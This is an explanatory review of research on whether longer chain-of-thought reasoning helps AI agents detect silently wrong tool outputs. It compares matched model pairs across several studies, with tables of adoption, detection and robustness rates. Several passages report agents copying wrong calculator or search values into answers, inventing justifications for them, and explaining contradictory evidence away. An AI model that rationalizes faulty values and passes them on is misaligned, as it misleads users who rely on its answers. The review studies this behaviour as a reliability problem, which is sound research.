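# Whether longer chain-of-thought reasoning helps AI agents catch silently wrong tool outputs

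## Silent tool faults and the models being compared

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a calculator, a search engine or a shop's order database, that it can call during a task. When a tool reports an error, the agent can react to the message, but sometimes a tool returns a wrong value that looks like any other. Only the agent's own checking can then keep that value from the user. Many agents now run on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer or act. The extra thinking might lead an agent to check more of what its tools return, but it might also help the agent explain a wrong value away. Researchers have tested both possibilities, and the newer comparisons conflict.

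### How a wrong value reaches the agent

A language model cannot run a tool itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the procedure for Claude models. A developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. Code outside the model carries out the request and adds the output to the conversation, and the model then makes another call or answers. The model has no access to the tool's code, only to its own request and the output.

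A tool result can include a flag that marks it as an error. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the sample result of a successful weather lookup is the text "15 degrees", and the sample failure is a connection error with an extra field, "is_error", set to "true". Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models with tools, and *Errors*, part of its developer guide, likewise describes a tool error as an ordinary result with a flag, which the model reads and recovers from.

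A tool fault is loud if the response contains a visible sign of failure, such as an error message. A silent tool fault is a well-formed response with wrong content and no error message. If a weather service returns "15 degrees" when it is 25, the response is identical to a correct report of 15 degrees.

Silent faults have ordinary causes. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) mentions a cache that returns a stale value of the right type. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) points to search tools that pass on errors in their sources, and to other models that write faulty reports on work the agent has delegated to them.

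Agents are much less likely to react to a fault when there is no error message. Kraishan ran six models on multi-step tasks such as booking travel and managing files, and placed a single fault in some of the runs. The loud faults were a timeout, a tool that had disappeared, and a renamed parameter that made the call fail. Silent faults let the call succeed but altered the result, for instance by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list. The agents treated loud faults as a problem in 91.3% of runs and silent ones in 58.8%. Timing does not explain the gap, because timeouts and altered values typically occurred at the same step, and agents still reacted to the timeouts in 91.6% of runs.

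### A calculator that returns 351

Suppose a user asks an agent for 17 × 23 and the calculator returns 351. The right answer is 391. The wrong value has the right number of digits and the right last digit, and it is only about 10% too low, so a glance will not expose it. A short calculation will: 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51, which together make 391. The agent might respond in any of these ways:

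- It adopts the value and answers 351.
- It answers 351 and warns the user that the calculator may be wrong.
- It recomputes the product and answers 391.
- It calls the calculator again, which helps if the fault was temporary and otherwise produces 351 a second time.
- It invents a reason why 351 is right, for example that 17 × 20 is 340 and the remaining part adds 11.

An invented reason of that sort is a rationalization, which makes the wrong value seem to fit without testing it. A user who reads only the final answer cannot tell rationalization from plain adoption of the value. The difference shows up in the reasoning trace (the text of the chain of thought), which users may see in full, in summary or not at all.

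Suppose a customer asks about a parcel, and the order database returns "delivered" while the parcel is still in a warehouse. The agent can't calculate the true status, so it can only compare the returned value with other evidence, such as the carrier's tracking page or the customer's remark that nothing has arrived. Kraishan gives similar examples, such as a fuel level higher than the tank can hold or a stock symbol for a different company from the one in the question. If no such evidence is available, the best that even a very careful agent can do is admit that it has not confirmed the status.

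Experiments differ in which of these situations they create. Yang and colleagues first tested 14 models without tools. On average, the models correctly answered 85.3% of the arithmetic problems that were later paired with a faulty code executor, and 54.7% of the factual questions that were paired with corrupted web searches. The models therefore usually had the means to find the error in the arithmetic test, but often lacked them in the search test.

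### What makes a model a reasoning model

A standard chat model answers without an extended phase of thinking. Developers usually produce a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model makes many attempts and a score determines which of them become more likely. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this. DeepSeek started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and gave it problems with known answers. For each problem, the model wrote a group of attempts, each with reasoning followed by an answer. Training made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and attempts that scored below it less likely. For example, if three of eight attempts are right and score 1, and the other five score 0, the average is 3/8, so the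 three right attempts become more likely and the five wrong ones less likely.

During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was scored on its final answers and format, but not on its reasoning. Even so, its responses grew longer as training went on, and it began to verify its steps and try other approaches. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-R1 went through further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

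It is hard to predict from this training how such a model will treat its tools. A model that has learned to recheck its own algebra may also recheck a calculator's output. But the training did not reward it for checking values from outside, and at publication DeepSeek-R1 could not use calculators or search engines at all.

### Four ways to compare

To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers need two models, or two settings of one model, that differ in reasoning and in as little else as possible.

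One way to compare models with and without thinking is to switch it on and off in a single model, as Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers first trained their flagship models to reason, then added the ability to answer without thinking. When thinking is off, the software starts the reply with an empty thinking block, and the model has learned to respond directly after it, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains. This comparison holds the model's weights (the numbers set by training) constant, but it cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the model has had that training whether the switch is on or off.

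Sibling models are a looser match. Kraishan compared a reasoning model with a standard one in each of three families, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, and gave the reasoning models up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) for thinking. Siblings share a developer and often a base model, as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 do, but their later training differs in many ways, any of which could produce a gap between them. Researchers use the term "matched pair" both for siblings and for one model with thinking on and off.

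Researchers can also follow one model through reasoning training. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained a standard model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to reason about tool problems and tested a saved copy, or checkpoint, from every 100 steps. They studied invented tool use, not faulty tool results. The checkpoints share a starting model, data and reward but differ in how much training they have had. Because training can change more than reasoning, they added a control run with the same data, reward and settings, in which the model called tools without writing any reasoning first.

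In some of the strongest current models, users can vary the amount of thinking but can't turn it off. OpenAI's "reasoning effort" setting ranges from "none" to "max", depending on the model. OpenAI's *Model guidance* rules out "none" for GPT-6.1 Sol, although OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists it for GPT-6.1 Terra. Thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to the model table in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*.

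Comparing effort settings holds the model's weights constant but can change more than the length of its reasoning. LiteLLM's *Anthropic Effort Parameter*, a third-party guide, says that Claude's effort setting also affects the answer text and tool calls. An agent on low effort might therefore skip a second calculator call to save tokens, regardless of what it concluded about the first result. On simple tasks it may not think at all, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, so an experimenter has to check that it reasoned at all.

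### What the experiments count

Suppose an agent receives a wrong value from its calculator in 100 runs and a correct value in another 100. The main measures are then simple fractions, here with invented numbers:

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | Final answers that contain the wrong value, out of all runs in which the agent received it | 40/100 |
| Override rate | The same, but only on questions the model answers correctly without a tool | 24/80 |
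| Detection rate | Runs in which the agent treats the wrong result as a problem, in words or by what it does next | 70/100 |
| False alarm rate | Runs in which the agent treats a correct result as a problem | 10/100 |
| Warning rate | Adopting runs in which the final answer tells the user that the result may be wrong | 4/40 |

Adoption and detection can overlap. In the example, the two counts add up to 110 across 100 runs, so in at least ten runs the agent treated the value as a problem and passed it on anyway.

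Adoption is not always a mistake in judgement. People give agents tools to supply what the model lacks, so an agent with no better information has some reason to go with the tool. To account for this, Yang and colleagues also ask each model every question three times without a tool, and count the question towards the override rate if at least two answers are right.

The detection rate should be read alongside the false alarm rate, since an agent that rejected every output would detect every fault. Detection is the hardest of the measures to assess. Kraishan had a language model judge each case from the tool call, the result and what the agent said next, without being told whether there was a fault. The judge agreed with a human coder in 85.9% of the cases that both had labelled. An agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counts as having missed it. In fault-free runs where the tool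 call had succeeded, the judge labelled the agent as reporting a problem 26.8% of the time, so the 58.8% detection rate for silent faults is about 32 points above the false alarm rate.

### The broken calculator of 2024

Sun, Min and colleagues studied this question in *Tools Fail* (2024), before today's reasoning models, using chain of thought requested in the prompt. They generated 300 equations, each with three random integers and two operations from addition, subtraction and multiplication, and showed five models each equation with a calculator's output. They made the calculator faulty by replacing a digit (25 became 21), adding or removing digits (205), or flipping the sign (−25). The 351 in place of 391 is a replaced-digit error.

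Sun and colleagues gave the models two tasks. In the first, the model was given a wrong calculator output and had to answer the equation. In the second, it only had to accept or reject the output. For this task, they mixed the 300 wrong outputs with 300 correct ones, so accepting everything would score 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent for prompts with no hint that the calculator might be wrong.

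| Model | Answering, no chain of thought | Answering, chain of thought | Accept or reject, no chain of thought | Accept or reject, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23 | 46 | 79 | 70 |
| GPT-4 | 76 | 86 | 92 | 96 |
| Command-R | 16 | 29 | 62 | 59 |
| Command-R+ | 57 | 60 | 83 | 73 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 84 | 93 | 92 | 95 |

GPT-3.5 solved 85% of the equations with its best prompt and no calculator, so weak arithmetic does not explain the low scores in the first column. With the broken calculator, models tended to copy the wrong output and give what Sun and colleagues call a "hallucinated justification". Chain of thought helped all five models answer correctly. For GPT-3.5, a short disclaimer that the tool can be wrong helped even more, raising its score from 23% to 53% without chain of thought and from 46% to 81% with it.

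On the accept-or-reject task, chain of thought improved two models and made three worse. Most of the errors under chain of thought were rejections of correct outputs, which happened after the model miscopied the terms of the equation into its reasoning. Sun and colleagues suspect that solving the equation and judging the tool at the same time was too much for the models. The design may also explain why the results differed between the two tasks. Every output in the answering task was wrong, so a model lost nothing by distrusting the calculator, while the accept-or-reject task penalized false alarms.

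They also tried a less artificial setting, where GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro judged the outputs of a simulated household robot's tools. Performance was measured by F1, which falls when a model misses faults or raises false alarms. With no hint in the prompt, chain of thought raised F1 on the movement-planning tool from 43 to 57 for GPT-4o and from 49 to 64 for Gemini. On the object-recognition tool, GPT-4o stayed at 68 and Gemini rose from 60 to 67. Here too the models rejected many acceptable outputs, often over mistakes that didn't affect the robot's task.

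These results apply only loosely to current agents. The basic calculator prompt already had a "Thought" field for the model to fill in, so even the condition without chain of thought included some reasoning. The models also judged a single output that the experimenters had placed in the prompt, whereas an agent calls the tool itself and receives the output partway through a longer task.

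## The case that longer reasoning protects an agent

The case for reasoning models is that self-checking, which DeepSeek-R1-Zero picked up in training, carries over to tool use. If a calculator wrongly returns 351 for 17 × 23, a model that can reason at length can work out the product itself, compare it with 351, look for anything in the task that favours one number over the other, and call the calculator again. A standard model has fewer chances to do any of this.

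### What each step requires

A model can only compare a tool's output with its own answer if it is able to work one out. Sun and colleagues found that their models rejected wrong calculator outputs more often on equations they could solve without a calculator, though the larger models also caught many errors on equations they had got wrong. Some reasoning models have an answer before they call the tool. In one case described in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved a problem in its reasoning and then ran Python to confirm the result. A model that hands the whole calculation to Python has nothing to compare with the output unless it thinks again once the output arrives. Even an agent that already has an answer cannot test the output if it does all its thinking before the call. In a post on its "think" tool, Anthropic distinguishes extended thinking, which Claude does before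 it starts a response, from a pause to think partway through one.

A model can easily see that its answer differs from a tool's, but the mismatch doesn't show which is wrong. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examines the errors of four models on four difficult datasets. For every combination of model and dataset, at least 15% of the errors were cases where the tool was right and the model stuck to its own wrong reasoning. So the model also needs to judge how reliable its own answer is. For 17 × 23, it can check its answer of 391 by working out the product a second way: 20 × 23 − 3 × 23 = 460 − 69 = 391. Sun and colleagues suggested having the model write its own answer first and then compare it with the tool's in a separate call, but a reasoning model has room for both steps in one trace.

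A model that can't work out the answer may still be able to check it against a rule the answer must satisfy. The remainder after division by 23 can't be 40, the product of two positive numbers can't be negative, and a head of government can't be named 11. Such a check only helps if the wrong value breaks the rule, and 351 breaks none of the obvious ones. Other evidence can also expose an error, such as a second tool's conflicting output.

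Calling a tool again helps only if the second call can return something new. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) keeps the agent fixed and varies only the accuracy of its tool feedback. Agents could recover from misleading feedback when correct evidence arrived later in the task, but when the feedback stayed misleading, they did worse than agents that got no feedback. Sun and colleagues point out that the model also has to guess the source of an error, because a wrong output can come from a bad input, missing context or the tool itself. An agent that attributes the error to its own code will rewrite the code, run it on the same broken executor and get another wrong number.

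### Do reasoning models check more?

There is some evidence that longer reasoning helps. Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues built an agent that plans radiation treatment for tumours that have spread to the brain, described in *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning* (2025). The agent adjusts the settings of the planning software, reads the doses that the software calculates, and tries again, for up to ten rounds. For each of 41 past patients, it made one plan with a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and one with a standard model, Llama 3.1-70B. A script then searched the agent's text for certain phrases. "Would exceed" and "checking whether" counted as verifying a limit before acting, and "reverting" and "instead" counted as self-correction. The script found 457 verifications and 735 self-corrections from QwQ, and none of either from Llama.

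Those counts exaggerate the contrast by an unknown amount, because a model that writes out its thinking gives the script far more text to match. The two models also come from different developers and differ in size and training, and Nusrat and colleagues say they cannot fully separate the effect of reasoning from those differences. The plans differed much less than the text. Both versions of the agent met the clinical criteria for tumour coverage, with medians of 96.8% for QwQ and 96.2% for Llama.

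A bigger limitation is that the experiment didn't test silent tool faults. QwQ checked whether its next plan would break a dose limit, but nobody made the planning software report a wrong dose, so we don't know whether QwQ would have noticed one.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) provides similar evidence from problems such as competition mathematics. When responses contained a failure, such as a logical slip or a shortcut, thinking models still reached the right answer at 2.3 to 2.7 times the rate of instruct models on reasoning-heavy benchmarks, although instruct models did better on LogiQA2, a logic test. But these failures were in the model's own reasoning, and a wrong value from a tool comes from outside it, so there is no faulty step for the model to find.

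### Fourteen models and three corrupted tools

Yang and colleagues tested the claim directly. They gave 14 models three tools, each with its own task, and altered only the part of the tool's response that was relevant to the answer.

The web-search task used 418 factual questions from FreshQA, a collection that labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. The agents wrote their own queries, and another language model rewrote the real search results to support a wrong answer. An agent looking for the German chancellor, for example, might find Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. In other runs it might find "11", the answer to a different question, or "Teslan Fengrave", an invented name.

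In the sub-agent task, the agent had to summarize three named documents and could delegate each one to a second language model, which returned five sentences. The agent never saw the source text. The 45 documents were nineteenth-century novels, well-known papers, and papers too recent for any of the models to have seen in training. A corrupted summary either replaced a headline claim with a false one or kept the true claims and added a false one. In one replacement, the false claim was that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses convolution instead of attention.

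The code executor was tested with 300 arithmetic problems, 50 for each of six operations. It ran the agent's Python code correctly, but the experimenters then multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor r = 1 + p/100. The value of p was between 1 and 100 for smaller errors and between 101 and 10,000 for larger ones. In half the problems, they also reversed the sign. With p = 10, r is 1.1, so a true result of 391 would come back as 430.1 or about 355.5, or as the negative of one of these.

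The factor stayed the same across all calls for a given problem, so running the same code again only repeated the error. An agent could have discovered that the executor was broken by running a calculation whose answer it already knew. With a factor of 1.1, for example, 1 + 1 would have returned 2.2.

A fixed rule graded the arithmetic. For the other two tasks, a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, judged whether the final answer contained the planted content. Three people independently labelled a sample to validate the judge, which matched their majority label in 98.5% of 200 search runs and 94.4% of 126 document summaries. The second figure excludes 29 summaries on which all three people gave different labels, so the sub-agent results are less certain. In both samples the judge missed planted content more often than it falsely reported it, so the true adoption rates may be slightly higher than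 the published ones.

Averaged over the 14 models, agents adopted the plausible search error in 68.0% of the runs in which they received it, the replaced claim in 40.1%, and the smaller code errors in 35.5%. The override rates, which count only questions a model gets right without the tool, were 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5%, respectively. Agents adopted even unrelated answers, such as "11", in 12.6% of search runs.

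### With and without thinking

The 14 models include two matched pairs, Qwen3-235B and the smaller Qwen3-30B, each tested without and with thinking. The table gives both rates in percent, first without thinking and then with it.

| Tool | Planted error | Adoption, 235B | Adoption, 30B | Override, 235B | Override, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Plausible | 75.7 → 57.7 | 81.9 → 63.1 | 66.4 → 44.1 | 75.2 → 38.5 |
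| Search | Unrelated | 19.0 → 11.7 | 19.7 → 11.9 | 12.0 → 6.8 | 12.8 → 4.3 |
| Search | Invented | 47.7 → 36.2 | 47.3 → 30.9 | 43.9 → 30.2 | 41.7 → 15.3 |
| Sub-agent | Replaced claim | 38.6 → 35.5 | 42.2 → 32.5 | 21.4 → 22.7 | 21.5 → 24.0 |
| Sub-agent | Added claim | 23.8 → 16.3 | 24.8 → 14.4 | 13.7 → 10.9 | 20.9 → 4.2 |
| Code executor | Smaller | 37.9 → 19.2 | 52.2 → 39.4 | 34.0 → 17.0 | 52.2 → 37.0 |
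| Code executor | Larger | 20.4 → 9.8 | 26.8 → 30.9 | 18.8 → 8.1 | 22.6 → 27.2 |

This is the best evidence that reasoning protects an agent. Thinking lowered adoption in 13 of the 14 comparisons. For plausible search errors, it lowered adoption by at least 18 points in both sizes. For the code executor, Yang and colleagues compared the members of each pair problem by problem. Three of the four gaps favour thinking, and for each of those three, the probability of chance producing such a gap was at most 1 in 10,000.

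If thinking works by producing an answer to compare with the tool's, it should help most where the model is likely to answer correctly without the tool. The results for search tools are consistent with this. On facts that never change, thinking cut the adoption of plausible errors from 70.7% to 41.8% in the larger pair and from 77.5% to 45.2% in the smaller one. On fast-changing facts, where there is good reason to rely on the search engine, adoption fell less, from 82.1% to 69.8% in the larger pair and from 82.8% to 76.8% in the smaller one.

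In arithmetic, the effect of thinking is less consistent. With thinking, the rate at which the larger model adopted wrong answers fell from 11.3% to 0.0% for sums and from 37.3% to 6.0% for quotients, but only from 48.7% to 45.3% for exponentiation, which is hard to do by hand. But the rate barely changed for remainders either, and the smaller model adopted wrong products as often with thinking as without.

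Thinking also made the models much better at arithmetic. Without a tool, the larger model solved 68.8% of the problems when it didn't think and 91.1% when it did, and the smaller one went from 65.6% to 87.6%. Part of the drop in adoption could come from this added skill rather than a greater readiness to doubt a tool. The distinction makes little difference to a user, but it matters for predicting what happens in tasks where thinking adds no skill. The override rate can only partly separate these explanations, because it is calculated on a different set of solvable problems for each model. The thinking models' sets are larger and presumably include harder problems, so I think the fall in the override rate on the smaller code errors is real.

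### Results that cut against the view

On replaced claims from the sub-agent, thinking lowered adoption but slightly raised the Qwen models' override rates, from 21.4% to 22.7% and from 21.5% to 24.0%. These rises are too small to show that thinking did harm. The Qwen models could state the true claim unaided for only about a quarter to a third of the documents, so each override rate is based on only a few texts. Even the average over all 14 models has a 95% interval from 14.9% to 40.7%. Still, these results don't show the protection seen in search.

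In the smaller pair, Qwen3-30B adopted more of the larger code errors with thinking (30.9%) than without (26.8%). This result is odder because an output that is at least twice or at most half the true value should be easier to catch. A gap of that size would turn up by chance about 8% of the time, so it may be noise. Still, thinking seems to have brought this model no visible benefit on these errors.

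Even with thinking, the models also adopted many wrong values. The code-executor figures average over two halves with very different results. The larger model with thinking adopted only 2.2% of the smaller errors when the experimenters reversed the sign, but 36.2% when the sign stayed right. For the smaller model with thinking, the figures were 13.8% and 65.1%. An ordinary software fault would rarely reverse a sign, so the higher figures are probably the better guide to practice. Both thinking models usually mentioned a conflict in their reasoning before they passed the value on, so not all the adoptions came from failing to notice a problem.

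Differences between model families are larger than the effect of thinking within the Qwen family. These are the results for the smaller code errors in some of the other models:

| Model | Correct without a tool | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.2% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini-3.7-flash | 94.0% | 8.3% |
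| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 93.0% | 4.9% |

GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.7-flash are about equally good at the arithmetic, and both ran at medium reasoning effort, but one adopted seven times as many wrong values as the other. Neither arithmetic ability nor the nominal effort setting explains the difference. GPT-5.4-nano hardly ever adopted the wrong number when it came from the user instead of the tool.

Yang and colleagues also ran four frontier models on 90 of the search questions, with plausible errors. Adoption was 52.0% for GPT-5.4, 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48.9% for Grok 4.6, and override ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%. Each model had only one run per question, so the margins are wide (37.7% to 61.5% for Opus 4.8's adoption rate), and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The experiment didn't include non-thinking versions of the four models, so it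 shows that strong models were still easy to mislead but not what reasoning contributed.

Models did poorly on harder tasks. In one test, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts that they could read only through a sub-agent's report. When a decisive sentence in the report was false, they chose the answer it supported 94.7% of the time. In another, six models had to look up a fact and then calculate with it. Their accuracy fell from above 98% with working tools to between 19.8% and 26.2% when both tools were corrupted. These tests had no matched pairs either, but the first shows that an agent can do little when the tool is its only access to the evidence.

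The Qwen results also do not show whether longer thinking protects better than shorter thinking, because the experiment compares thinking with no thinking. According to the appendices, Yang and colleagues ran their reasoning configurations only at medium effort, not low or high. In search, they allowed these configurations up to 24,000 output tokens, compared with 8,000 for the others.

### More pairs, with mixed faults

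*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers more model families. It adds tool faults to two benchmarks of interactive tasks and a set of search questions, and its results include eight pairs of models with and without thinking. Across the 24 comparisons under tool faults, the thinking version had a higher success rate in 17, the same rate in five and a lower rate in two. Many of the gaps are only one or two percentage points, which is within the variation between runs.

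Some of the advantage comes from thinking improving the agent's performance in general. On τ²-bench, one of the interactive benchmarks, thinking raised Qwen3-Max's success rate from 34% to 56% when tools were faulty, but it gave a larger gain, from 57% to 87%, when they worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results better support the view that thinking protects against faults, because it added nine points when tools were faulty (48% to 57%) and only two when they worked (71% to 73%).

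These scores mix silent faults with loud ones such as failed calls, so the nine points may come partly from better handling of error messages. Wang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their data, because in most scenarios the thinking models lost a larger share of their normal performance when the tools were faulty. After reading the models' reasoning, they explain that these models tend to mistake a faulty output for a meaningful signal and build an argument around it.

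## The case that reasoning models notice less and explain faults away

A long chain of thought might also make an agent worse at catching faults. On this view, extra reasoning mainly helps a model decide what to do next and explain everything it has read, and the model uses wrong tool values for both. For example, if the order database wrongly lists a parcel as delivered and the customer says that nothing arrived, the contradiction should prompt a check. A model that reasons at length might instead infer that a neighbour took the parcel in, and draft a reply suggesting that the customer ask next door.

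Kraishan suggests that models use the thinking phase more to generate an alternative course of action than to check a returned value against what the task implies. Wang and colleagues argue that thinking models explain away faulty outputs because developers usually remove such faults from training data. A model trained only on problems whose stated facts are true has had little reason to learn that a surprising fact may be false.

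It is easier to test whether reasoning models notice less than whether they explain faults away. An experimenter can count detections in matched pairs, but someone has to read what the models wrote and decide what counts as explaining a fault away.

### Three matched pairs

The main evidence that reasoning models notice less is Kraishan's comparison of sibling models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The 24 tasks come from the public Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard and run in simulated environments such as a file system, a trading interface and a car's controls. In each task, a simulated user makes a median of five requests in turn. Each model did every task twice without a fault and twice with each of four faults, three loud and one silent. An extra set of runs tested the Claude pair with an added instruction to check results, bringing the total to 1,920 runs. The analysis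 covers 1,694 of these, because in the other 226 the fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

A fault occurred only once per run. After a tool returned an altered value, the next call to it returned the correct one, so an agent that doubted the value could have corrected the error by calling the tool again.

Kraishan matched each reasoning model's runs with its standard sibling's on the same task, fault and repetition, which gave 450 pairs. Across all four faults, the reasoning models detected them 9.3 percentage points less often (95% interval 5.3 to 14.3) and changed their next action 10.4 points more often (5.6 to 15.7). Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, with an interval from 9.3 points lower to 4.5 points higher, so there is no clear difference. The table gives the percentages by family, with the standard model first.

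| Family | Detected the fault | Changed its next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 88.2 → 82.0 | 70.8 → 75.2 | 68.3 → 66.5 |
| DeepSeek | 82.5 → 78.6 | 65.9 → 74.6 | 42.1 → 38.9 |
| Qwen | 84.0 → 67.5 | 74.8 → 92.6 | 46.6 → 44.2 |

The results go in the same direction in all three families, but most of the evidence comes from Qwen. Its detection gap is large and would rarely arise by chance (p = .003), and it is the only family with a reliable difference in changes of plan. Claude's detection gap is barely significant in the matched runs (p = .042) and not significant when the analysis includes all of that family's fault runs (p = .209). DeepSeek's gap could easily be due to chance. Kraishan says that three pairs cannot establish a general property of reasoning models.

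A technical problem also affects the comparison between the two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as plain text in its message, on average in 1.8 turns per run, and those calls never ran. This fault came from how the model worked with this interface, and it makes any comparison of what the two models did after a tool failed less reliable.

The finding that reasoning models change plans more often is weaker than it sounds. Kraishan counted a change of plan whenever the agent's next call used a different tool or different arguments from the faulty call. That is a fair sign of adaptation after an error message. But after a silent fault, an agent that believes the wrong value and moves on to the next step also makes a different call. Some of the extra plan changes may therefore come from agents that did not notice the fault. If so, the higher rate of plan changes partly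 reflects the lower rate of noticing faults.

The recovery figures also need careful reading. A run counted as recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. But two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and only 41.7% of the time for both DeepSeek models and the Qwen reasoning model. A measure this noisy could easily hide a difference of a few points. It also doesn't cover what the agent tells the user. If a trading tool returns a wrong balance and the agent repeats it, nothing in the account changes and the run can still count as recovered. Two sibling models could therefore have equal recovery rates even if one passes on many more wrong values than the other.

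The 9.3-point gap is limited evidence about silent faults, because it pools them with three kinds of loud ones and because the measure of detection depends on what the agents wrote. It is also limited evidence about long reasoning, since the reasoning models had only 2,048 tokens for thinking and the experiment therefore compares short thinking with none. I would still take the result seriously, because anyone who believes reasoning models are the more careful choice would expect the opposite gap.

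### General ability and fault handling

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that agents do not necessarily get better at handling silent faults as they get better at other things. If they did, the view would be less plausible. The study built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools, mapped every valid route through each task, and placed faults at chosen points. Some faults were loud and others silent, and either kind could be temporary or permanent. A temporary fault affected only the first call, so retrying was enough.

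Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when the tools worked, 49% when a tool failed once with an error message, and less than 6% when a tool instead returned one wrong output. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71%, 60% and 7% in the same conditions. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to over-trust in the corrupted outputs. Even when a prompt warned of tool failures and outlined how to recover, their nine models recovered on average from 81% of temporary faults that produced an error message and about 28% of temporary silent ones.

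Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in completing tasks with working tools, but only 4.9 points in recovering from faults. Six models from several developers are a small sample for a trend line, and size is not a measure of reasoning. None of the comparisons tests the same model with thinking on and off. They do undermine the assumption that a more capable agent will be more careful.

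### Do thinking models lose more when tools are faulty?

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models and concluded that thinking models are less robust in most scenarios. An automated generator added five types of noise to user messages, such as ambiguous or contradictory instructions. It also added five types to tool outputs: failed calls, incomplete responses, wrong facts, misleading additions and useless extra text.

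One example is a baggage lookup. The correct response lists an economy ticket and one bag, while the version with wrong facts lists a first-class ticket and three bags. The misleading version gives the correct number of bags but adds a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra baggage without fees. Only the version with wrong facts is a silent fault in the strict sense, though the misleading note could do the same damage.

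Wang and colleagues tuned the noise generator's instructions to harm a reference agent as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They name OpenAI's o3 as an example of such an agent. Since o3 is a reasoning model, this might tilt the test against reasoning models, but o3's own results show little sign of that. On τ²-bench, its success rate fell from 70% to 57% under tool noise, the smallest proportional fall of any model tested.

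Wang and colleagues measure robustness by the relative fall in success rate, which is the drop under noise divided by the normal score, because success rates under noise partly reflect general ability. On τ²-bench, noise reduced Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate from 71% to 48% without thinking, a relative fall of 32%, and from 73% to 57% with thinking, a relative fall of 22%. By this measure, thinking made this model more robust.

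The scores in the paper's main table allow the same calculation for all eight matched pairs and all three task groups. VitaBench consists of interactive tasks such as ordering deliveries, and "search" is the average of two sets of questions that take several lookups to answer. The figures below are the relative drops in score under tool noise, in percent, first without thinking and then with it.

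| Model | τ²-bench | VitaBench | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 32 → 22 | 17 → 20 | 15 → 17 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 37 → 33 | 23 → 16 | 21 → 21 |
| GLM-4.6 | 35 → 25 | 20 → 18 | 17 → 23 |
| GLM-4.5 | 32 → 30 | 29 → 26 | 18 → 18 |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 → 36 | 36 → 28 | 23 → 33 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 39 → 37 | 24 → 10 | 23 → 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 → 38 | 31 → 31 | 19 → 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45 → 47 | 38 → 52 | 29 → 19 |

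On τ²-bench, the thinking version's score fell less in six of the eight pairs. On VitaBench, it fell less in five, more in two and equally in one. Many of these gaps are too small to be meaningful, since the underlying scores vary by one to four points between runs, but they don't support the claim that thinking makes agents less robust. In search, however, three models' scores fell more with thinking, by up to ten points for Qwen3-Max. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell less, and the two versions fell equally, to within a point, in the other four pairs.

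The discrepancy remains when the average covers every configuration in the table, not just the matched pairs. Thinking models lost 31% on τ²-bench, compared with 38% for the others, and 21% on VitaBench, compared with 26%. They lost more only in search, 22% compared with 18%. It is unclear how the scenario-by-scenario comparison that Wang and colleagues rely on gave the opposite result.

Failed calls did the most damage of the five types of tool noise, so the overall drops in score are limited evidence about silent faults. The appendix separates the types but covers fewer pairs of thinking and non-thinking versions. For wrong facts in the interactive tasks, Qwen3-Max and Doubao can each be compared in four scenarios, and the thinking version dropped less in six of the eight comparisons. In search, GLM-4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash can each be compared on two question sets, and the thinking version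 dropped more in all four comparisons. On one set, GLM-4.6 fell from 41% to 37% without thinking and from 45% to 34% with it. On the other, it fell from 51% to 44% without thinking and from 47% to 33% with it.

So the remaining, narrower claim is that thinking can make a model more vulnerable to wrong facts in search results. This claim is based on two models and conflicts with the Qwen3 experiments by Yang and colleagues, in which models adopted fewer planted search errors when thinking. The appendix is also not fully reliable, because several of its rows are identical for different models, including the row for Qwen3-Max with thinking in one interactive scenario.

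### Longer reasoning over misleading text

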